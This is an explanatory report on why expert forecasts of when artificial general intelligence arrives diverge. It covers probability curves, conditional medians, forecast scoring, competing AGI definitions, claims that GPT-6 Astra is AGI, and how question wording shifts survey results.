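# Why expert AGI timeline estimates diverge and how to weigh them

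## What a timeline forecast states and how far apart today's forecasts are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, at least as well as they do it. An AGI timeline is a forecast of when such a system will arrive. Timelines come from surveys of AI researchers, panels of trained forecasters, small research groups that build mathematical models of AI progress, and the heads of AI companies. Their dates range from 2027 to the next century, and they often disagree about what would count as AGI.

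Over the past five years most of these dates have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, found this shift in surveys, in prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) and in models based on trends in computing power. Who is right matters to governments because some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, according to the review, events may overtake much of the preparation institutions now have in mind.

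### A probability for each year

Someone who answers "2035" might be nearly sure of that year or might be guessing at the middle of a 50-year range. A complete timeline avoids this ambiguity by assigning a probability to every year. The cumulative distribution adds up these probabilities to give the chance that AGI has arrived by a given year.

Anna, an invented forecaster, writes down her curve at the end of 2026. For now she is certain that AGI will come sometime this century.

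| By the end of | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's probability | 10% | 22% | 34% | 50% | 66% | 76% | 90% | 100% |

Anna's 10% point is 2028, her 50% point is 2035 and her 90% point is 2060. The 50% point is her median year, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as later. She gives a 22% chance to 2030 or earlier and a 24% chance to some year after 2045. Together, those two outcomes are almost as likely as everything in between, so she would not be proved wrong if AGI arrived in 2030 or had still not arrived in 2045. A newspaper would probably report that she "predicts AGI in 2035", which leaves out this uncertainty.

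The median also differs from the most likely year. If Anna spreads her probability evenly within each gap in the table, her most likely years are 2029 to 2032, at 6% each, well before her median. On the same assumption, her average year is about 2041, because the small probability she gives to dates late in the century makes the average later. Most published timelines have a similar shape, with probability concentrated in the near future and a long tail of later dates.

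Readers have confused these numbers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI appears in 2027, and many people took that year as the group's central estimate. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later.

A curve like Anna's also changes as time passes without AGI, even if she learns nothing else. Suppose 2030 ends without AGI. She removes the 22% she had put on the years up to then and rescales the remaining 78% to total 100%. Half of 78 is 39, so her new median falls where the old curve reaches 22 + 39 = 61%, which happens in 2039. Her median has moved four years later in four years. This shift follows entirely from her first forecast, though a critic might accuse her of continually moving the date.

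Forecasters sometimes publish several points on the probability curve instead of a single date. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind the 2027 scenario, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that a milestone called Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's own model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, but Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered both figures, partly to allow for problems that nobody had thought of. His two figures are more informative than a median because they also show that he sees a 20% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by January 2035.

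### When some of the probability is on "never"

Anna was certain that AGI would come, but most forecasters are not, because progress might stall for good, governments might forbid it, or a catastrophe might come first. If Anna puts 20% on "never" and keeps the shape of her curve for the other 80%, every probability in her table shrinks by a fifth. Her probability for 2035 drops from 50% to 40%, and she does not reach 50% until 2039.

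Anna now has two medians. The conditional median, 2035, is the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, assuming it ever does. The unconditional median, 2039, drops that assumption. The conditional median is always earlier, and the gap widens as the probability of "never" grows. If Anna put 40% on "never", her unconditional median would be about 2053. If she put more than 50% on it, she would have no unconditional median, because her curve would never reach 50%.

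The average breaks down sooner, because it needs a year for every outcome and "never" has no year. Substituting a very distant date doesn't solve this, because the result then depends almost entirely on the date chosen. With 20% on "never", Anna's average is about 2630 if the year 5000 stands in for "never" and about 3630 if the year 10,000 does. This is why careful forecasters report medians and other points on the curve, and why an "average AGI date" is suspect unless its author states how they treated "never" answers.

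One of the most quoted current forecasts, a median AGI date of 2050, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, trained forecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The heading over this result gives the 2050 median without the condition.

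The conditional median of 2050 can be roughly converted to an unconditional one. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the conditional forecasts of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of two separate answers as if they came from one person and assumes a straight line between the two points. Still, comparing the 2050 figure with an unconditional median from elsewhere makes the panel's forecast look seven or eight years earlier than it was.

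### How to score a forecast

A single forecast of 60% is hard to check because it is compatible with almost any outcome, but many forecasts together can be checked for calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as her probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance should happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If it rains on 30% of the days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

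The Brier score rewards forecasts that are both calibrated and informative. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

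Because the error is squared, a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. If she believes an event has probability q and announces p, she expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest only when p = q.

The same rule can score a timeline one year at a time. Suppose a second forecaster, Ben, puts 60% on AGI by the end of 2030, where Anna put 22%. If AGI has not arrived by then, Anna scores about 0.05 and Ben 0.36. If it has, Anna scores about 0.61 and Ben 0.16. One of them will score better in either case, but AGI arrives only once, and one event cannot show whose probabilities are better in general. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. People can already score forecasts of nearer and smaller things, such as results on AI tests, but inferring skill at dating AGI from skill at those takes a further argument.

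Superforecasters are people selected by researchers for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They have shown that they handle probabilities well, which most AI experts have not, but their record on AI is weaker. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, while AI experts had underestimated it by less.

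### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The table lists recent forecasts from groups that publish their numbers. Each row gives the forecast date of a different milestone, which the third column describes only briefly.

| Date of forecast | Source | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: automated researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human team without AI | 2027, for every author |
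| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
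| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| 2023 | AI researchers, Expert Survey on Progress in AI | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| 2023 | AI researchers, Expert Survey on Progress in AI | Full automation of labor (FAOL): for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply | 2116 |

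The first two rows come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They are therefore conditional forecasts, as LEAP's are, but the condition is of a different kind. For anyone who expects governments or companies to slow development substantially, these forecasts are earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen.

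They are also very recent, and this group's dates change quickly. At the start of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April their medians were mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change mainly to AI improving at long coding tasks faster than they expected. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, every author thought it likely in 2027.

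The biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues' forecast in the autumn was a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This is fair evidence that the August forecast was too narrow, though events rated that unlikely do sometimes happen. The November forecast rests heavily on the METR report, which gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate for the overall pace.

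The survey figures are the oldest in the table. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016, surveying people who publish at leading AI conferences. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* combined 774 researchers' answers on full automation into one curve, which reaches 50% in 2116, compared with 2164 a year earlier. Over the same year, the date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The group has since published its 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the 2023 medians are probably later than the dates researchers would give now.

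The medians in the table span 89 years, and the groups also disagree about the next decade. The LEAP experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%), while the November update gives 35% to 65% for reaching a milestone that requires at least as much skill before 2028. Part of the difference arises because the LEAP panel answered about six months earlier and its milestone adds conditions on cost and on agreement among the panelists, but these factors probably don't explain all of it.

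Some of the spread comes from individual experts' own uncertainty. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the survey data and suggested summarising them as a range, in which the median expert thinks the automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, 55 years later. Experts varied enormously around that median, and a quarter of them put the probability of automation by 2048 at 1% or less.

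Several things could produce this spread. Forecasters may be predicting different events, since the same survey put the similar-sounding HLMI and FAOL 69 years apart. Forecasters may be answering different wordings of one question, which Sarma and colleagues found can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years. They may start from different evidence or different reference classes, meaning the past cases they treat as comparable. Someone who extrapolates the last two years of AI research will get an earlier date than someone who starts from how long electricity took to change factories. Motives and selection may play a part, since company heads who predict AGI within five years are also raising money to build it, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to make a career of forecasting it. Some of the spread is uncertainty about something that has never happened. Sarma and colleagues report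 that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

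## Definitions of AGI and how much of the spread they explain

Part of the 89-year gap between the earliest and latest medians exists because the forecasts are about different events, as the term AGI has never had an agreed threshold. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997, in an article on military automation and its risks, and almost nobody noticed. Around 2001 a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". This history comes from 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site. A forecast, unlike a book title, needs a test for when a machine qualifies as AGI, so each group of forecasters wrote its own.

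### What each target requires

OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, points out that this definition is based on output, not consciousness or humanlike thought. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. That could matter a lot, since an AI might do most of the tasks on a list without doing the ones that account for most working hours or most wages.

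AI Impacts asked researchers about two targets, HLMI and FAOL. Both require machines to be better and cheaper than human workers, HLMI at every task and FAOL in every occupation. In an older survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI to mean something much easier, AI that matches an ordinary person in most professions. Sarma and colleagues use both meanings in one review, so a reader could easily apply a date for "every task" to the definition that covers only "most professions". Sarma and colleagues also write that FAOL requires economic deployment, although the survey question is only about whether machines could do the work.

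The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) uses the most detailed definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, and on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. It may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. In a footnote to its results, the Forecasting Research Institute also gives a looser version, "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which raises the standard of skill and drops the cost limit.

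The AI Futures Project forecasts several successive milestones. Its Automated Coder milestone concerns one occupation, software engineering, in a handful of firms. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues add that these tasks include adapting to new situations and learning new skills. They also say the definition assumes adequate resources, so high running costs would not disqualify a system.

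Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Modellers often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 to measure AGI roughly as psychologists measure human cognition. They used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested model of human cognition, to divide general intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. They then adapted existing psychological tests for AI, with a well-educated adult as the standard. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory. These scores are useful for tracking progress,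 but we can't tell from them which jobs a system at 57% could do.

The table compares the targets on four choices that a forecaster has to make, knowingly or not.

| Target | Physical work | Human standard | Cost limit | First existence or wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Not stated | Humans, level not stated | None | First existence |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Included | Human workers, level not stated | Cheaper than humans | First existence |
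| FAOL | Included | Human workers, level not stated | Cheaper than humans | First existence (machines "could be built") |
| LEAP's AGI | Excluded | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | On sale, and a panel majority agrees |
| Automated Coder | Excluded | An AI company's own engineers | None stated | First existence, inside one company |
| TED-AI | Excluded | Top experts | None | First existence |
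| Transformative AI | Not stated | None | None | Wide use |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score | Excluded | Well-educated adult | None | First existence |

An AI that did any office job better than the best specialist, and cost twenty times the specialist's salary to run, would count as TED-AI but fail LEAP's definition and HLMI. How soon it met LEAP's definition would depend mostly on how quickly its running costs fell. HLMI would take longer still, because it covers every task, including plumbing and surgery, and so depends on robots as well as software.

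### When the machine exists and when the economy changes

The difference in the table's last column is larger than it looks. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages. Capability existence begins when any system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when companies build that ability into widely used products and ways of working. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

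Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists usually forecast its effects on the economy. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right, but only if the effects come at least 15 years after the capability. That is a substantial claim, and the two may not agree on it. It has some historical support, since productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But software spreads faster than electric motors did, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might shorten the delay by helping with its own deployment.

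The choice of stage matters in practice. In policy exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Someone worried about an AI that can help design weapons cares about the first working copy, whereas a ministry planning for unemployment can watch the labour market.

Writers who focus on the dangers of AI add further endpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things people mean by "timelines", including the first system with a given capability, a physical impact on the world, the automation of AI research, and the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In his account, that moment could pass before AI is visibly in charge. If so, signs of transformation in economic statistics would be the wrong thing to watch for.

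Forecasters can also be unclear about what their dates mean. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) acknowledged that they had not been very clear whether they were forecasting when milestones would really appear or when they could appear if nothing slowed development. Their supplementary notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns, but some of them had been assuming there would be none. A reader comparing two of their earlier dates could have mistaken this difference in assumptions for a disagreement about technology. They now forecast the fastest technically feasible path.

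### The same forecasters, different targets

Asking the same forecasters about different definitions of AGI is a better way to test how much of the gap comes from the definitions, because comparing two groups with two definitions can't show this. Metaculus, a forecasting website where members of the public enter probabilities for future events, comes close to this test because it has run two AGI questions side by side since 2020.

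Both questions are about a single unified software system that meets a list of conditions. The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), lists tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily do. The first is a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which the machine must pass as human in conversation (Metaculus, 2023). The others cover commonsense reasoning, school mathematics and an old Atari game.

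The tasks on the harder list need only be achievable by some humans. According to a copy of the text in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, one is a two-hour Turing test in which judges can exchange text, images and audio with the system and try to expose it as a machine. The system must also do well on tests of academic knowledge and programming, and control a robot that can assemble a detailed model car.

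In late October 2025, the median forecast was October 2027 for the easier list and June 2033 for the harder one. The harder list's requirements for a tougher conversation, broader knowledge and a capable robot added about five years and eight months. This gap is a fairly clean estimate of the definition's effect, though the two crowds, of about 1,700 and 1,800 people, may not have been identical. The gap is smaller than the uncertainty about the harder list alone, for which the middle half of the forecast ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

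The medians also move while the lists stay the same. Metaculus's median for the harder one was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October, and April 2030 again in early December 2026. Sarma and colleagues put the 2020 median at about 2070. Neither list requires the system to hold down a job or to cost less than a person. Sarma and colleagues think this narrowness probably makes dates from such platforms earlier than those from surveys that use broader definitions.

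Changing the definition makes much less difference for the forecasters with the earliest dates. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder fell in 2028 in the April update he wrote with colleagues, and so did his August median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, although coding and research are very different targets. In the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, only months separate automating AI research from automating all white-collar work, the ability that defines TED-AI.

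The usual reason, which Mowshowitz gives, is that once AI can do AI research, it can build better AI, and the remaining abilities follow quickly. Someone who doubts this will expect each extra condition to take years. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed put 69 years between HLMI and FAOL, though much of that gap probably reflects the wording of the questions. No standard correction, such as "subtract six years", can turn a date for one definition into a date for another. The size of the correction depends on how fast the forecaster thinks AI will improve, and forecasters disagree about that.

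### Claims that AGI has already arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era." According to 虎嗅网, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. The companies have replaced the agreement's AGI-triggered clause with a fixed term. Three days later Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI's executives also differed among themselves. According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026), they put progress towards AGI at 80% and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026.

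The best evidence for the claims comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions and leaves it to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% on the organisers' standard set-up. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human. This is a serious result for anyone who defines general intelligence as the ability to learn new things efficiently, as François Chollet, the designer of the original ARC test, does. But the ARC Prize team, which runs the test, said it did not claim Astra was AGI.

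Astra scored lower on tests closer to ordinary work. 吴 reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on one that resembles real office processes. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concludes that the public evidence does not show superiority at most economically valuable work, the standard for AGI in OpenAI's charter.

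Nobody has shown that AI has met any of the other targets in the table either. HLMI and FAOL include all physical work. Astra's scores on office work are well below LEAP's threshold of 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI was making software engineers at AI companies about twice as fast, and that Automated Coder would require making them about 20 times as fast. Transformative AI would bring an extraordinary change in economic growth, which nobody has reported. Metaculus forecasters still don't expect their harder checklist to be met until 2030.

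Bauschard instead reads Brockman's remark as a historical claim that people will look back on this release as the start of a period, much as they now date the smartphone era to phones that lacked most of today's features. That claim is reasonable, but nobody can check it yet. On the opposing side, 虎嗅网 suggests that the dispute itself proves AGI has not arrived, because its arrival would end the dispute. This argument is weak because several incompatible definitions are in use, so a system could meet one and fail the others, and people would go on arguing.

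### Judging a milestone from close up

When Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was about 2070, a difference of five or six years between definitions hardly mattered. The median is now little more than three years away, so the same difference is longer than the time remaining. Definitions that were precise enough for forecasting AGI decades ahead are too rough for judging whether it has recently arrived.

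Uneven abilities make this worse. If AI improved at everything at the same rate, it would pass "most work", "nearly all work" and "all work" in quick succession, and the choice of words would matter little. A system that scores 97.6% in research-level mathematics and 41.4% in office routines can stay between those thresholds for a long time. The definitions in the table also don't state a success rate, which can greatly change what a system is judged able to do. 虎嗅网 reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

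Forecasters have tried two ways to avoid vague definitions, and both have drawbacks. Metaculus uses checklists, which make the outcome easy to judge but can miss what people care about, since a system could assemble the model car and still be a poor employee. LEAP has its panel vote, which stays closer to the ordinary idea of AGI but turns the question into a forecast of what experts will say, and they may take years to agree. A strict definition doesn't solve the problem either. HLMI requires AI to do every task, so a few difficult ones could delay its date until long after AI had changed most of the economy.

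The meaning of "AGI" has also changed over time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly before the Astra launch that AGI was extremely ill-defined, and came close to calling it an irrelevant marketing term. Mowshowitz writes that people who talk about timelines now typically mean the time until some form of superintelligence, a much higher bar. An old forecast of "AGI by 2030" and a new one may therefore refer to different things, even if the same person made both. The date of AGI may also remain unclear in hindsight. According to 吴, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will be able to find the turning point afterwards.

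### Disagreement that survives a shared definition

The most prominent forecasts give earlier dates for harder targets, the opposite of what we would expect if definitions explained most of the spread. TED-AI must match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while LEAP's AGI must only beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of their cognitive tasks. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds before 2028, and LEAP's experts have a median of 2050, assuming AGI comes this century. LEAP's cost limit, its requirement of commercial release and the time a panel takes to agree could account for several years of the gap, which is more than twenty years.

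People also disagree about targets that leave no room for interpretation. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, experts estimated the probability that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of them gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. In a smaller example from November 2026, Mowshowitz discussed the same milestone as the AI Futures Project, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in light of the same METR report on the pace of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues thought it likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz put the chance under 50%, though "not so far under".

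Sarma and colleagues also conclude that differences in definition cause some of the disagreement, but that a substantial part remains among people who have the same definition and information. This is an informed judgement, since they do not measure that part and say their review was not systematic. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether more computing power and data will take today's methods all the way to AGI, how quickly capable AI spreads through the economy, and how fast AI improves once it contributes to its own development. They consider the first question arguably the central one. Two people who answer it differently will give different dates for HLMI, for TED-AI and probably for Automated Coder.

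## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

A survey can separate the effect of a question's wording from differences in what people know by randomly assigning respondents different versions of the question. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, does this for every question about dates. It found that wording alone can shift the estimated date by decades.

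### How the survey works

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 people who had published in the previous year in six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. These were all the authors it could find contact details for. Earlier waves covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. About 15% responded, a total of 2,778 people.

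Each respondent follows a random path through part of the questionnaire, so 1,714 people forecast HLMI (every task) and 774 forecast FAOL (every occupation). Half of all respondents get the fixed-probabilities wording, which asks how many years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half get the fixed-years wording, which asks how likely the event is within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Each person's wording is assigned at random and stays the same throughout, so a large and consistent difference between the halves must come from the wording.

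Either way, a respondent supplies three points, and the analysts have to fit a full curve to them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues use a gamma distribution in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal account of the 2022 and 2023 waves. Its probability density at future time t is proportional to t^(k−1)·e^(−t/θ), where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. With only these two parameters, the curve usually can't fit all three points exactly. For a respondent who answers 5, 20 and 50 years, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ of about 17 years reaches 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20, but it reaches 90% only at about 53.

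Some fits are much worse than this one. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, tried flexible curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points and found that the combined result hardly changed.

Grace and colleagues combine the responses by averaging respondents' probabilities for each year. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may not be any respondent's own median year. Using the median probability for each year is also defensible and gives a noticeably different curve.

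| Wave | Respondents | HLMI reaches 50% | FAOL reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI question is conditional on human scientific activity continuing "without major negative disruption". Under that condition, the 2023 curve reaches 10% in 2027, whereas the FAOL curve does so in 2037.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published 1,580 responses in September 2026. Todd highlights one result, that the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. In the 2023 wave, the combined forecast for the same kind of problem was 27 years, or about 2050. Researchers had apparently not moved their dates for that task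 earlier over the year, even though the 2024 report's subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought". The four-year difference could be an artefact, because the two figures may come from different ways of combining answers, and one task out of dozens is a poor guide to the survey as a whole.

### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

In 2023, among respondents asked to name a year, the median answer gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those asked to name a probability, the median answer was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. These are raw answers from Adamczewski's reanalysis, before any curve-fitting or averaging. The table gives the median answers to all four versions.

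| Target | Asked for years (10%, 50% and 90% chance) | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The fitted curves show the same doubling. According to Grace and colleagues, the HLMI curve reaches 50% after 17 years with the fixed-probabilities wording and after 34 years with the fixed-years wording. AI Impacts gave the two equal weight to reach its headline date of 2047. The date would have been about 2040 with the first wording alone and about 2057 with the second. The paper's preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), acknowledges that nobody knows whether one wording is more accurate than the other.

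The effect also appears for a single job, retail salesperson. Respondents asked about fixed years gave a median chance of 50% that AI could do this job by 2043. Among those asked to name a year instead, only about 15% put their 50% date at 2043 or later.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also found a wording effect in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey. Of 2,652 invited researchers, 524 took part, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the factors tested, only the wording significantly predicted a respondent's timeline. The fixed-probabilities wording gave timelines 57% shorter, close to the halving in ESPAI. In ESPAI's larger sample, though, background also mattered: respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

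It is unclear why the wording matters so much. Of two possible explanations, the more likely seems to be that few researchers have a ready-made probability curve in mind, so they work out an answer when asked, starting from the numbers in the question (a 50% chance, or a span of 10 years). The other is that asking for the year with a 90% chance presupposes that the event will happen, so respondents who think it may never come set that doubt aside. But that doubt should mostly delay the 90% year and barely affect the 10% year, which also doubles, from 5 years to 10.

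### Every task or every occupation

The second experiment compares HLMI with FAOL. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it seems they can also do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Respondents put FAOL 75 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they don't know the cause, but the survey's other answers can be used to test several explanations.

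Occupations might take some years longer to automate than tasks. A respondent may read "task" as a short, self-contained exercise, whereas a teacher or manager has to combine hundreds of tasks and decide which comes next. But deciding what to do next is itself a task, and HLMI covers every task. To expect a delay of most of a lifetime, a respondent would have to believe that machines could beat people at every task, including that one, and still need that long to combine them.

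The preprint suggests that respondents may think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. This would make HLMI the easier target, since it would exclude robotics. But this is probably not the full explanation. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, sooner than the 24 years they gave for HLMI, so they were not expecting manual work to delay automation until the next century.

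Only the HLMI question includes the clause about disruption, so someone who fears war or a ban on research could consistently give HLMI an early date and FAOL a late one. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, HLMI has passed 50% by 2051, when FAOL is at 20%. If machines could do every occupation whenever they could do every task, the chance of FAOL by 2051 would be at least 50% multiplied by the chance that science continues undisturbed. For that product to be as low as 20%, respondents would need to put the chance of undisturbed science at 40% or less, which means thinking a major disruption by 2051 is at least 60% likely. Very few AI researchers can think that, so the clause probably explains only a small part of the gap.

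Respondents may also have estimated when automation would spread rather than when it would be feasible. The FAOL question includes the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", but such instructions are easy to miss, as Sarma and colleagues' misreading of FAOL showed. This mistake could add many years to the estimates, but even a delay of four decades, as long as the slowest gains from factory electricity took, would cover only a little over half of the 69 years.

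Before estimating when FAOL would arrive, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Psychologists have found that people judge an event differently when someone spells out its parts, an effect called unpacking. Here it would draw attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate. Respondents named computing and mathematical jobs most often (91 times), followed by jobs in the natural and social sciences (77 times), which suggests that many of these AI researchers expected work like their own to be among the last automated.

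Another result from the survey supports unpacking. Respondents forecast that AI would take 27 years to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty but 24 years to reach HLMI, which should include that task. Different people answered the two questions, and the three-year difference could be chance, but it suggests that respondents asked about "every task" do not think of the hardest one. Still, if respondents had only raised their FAOL date to match their hardest task, FAOL would come out near 2050. Unpacking can therefore explain why the FAOL date is later than the HLMI date, but not why it is so much later.

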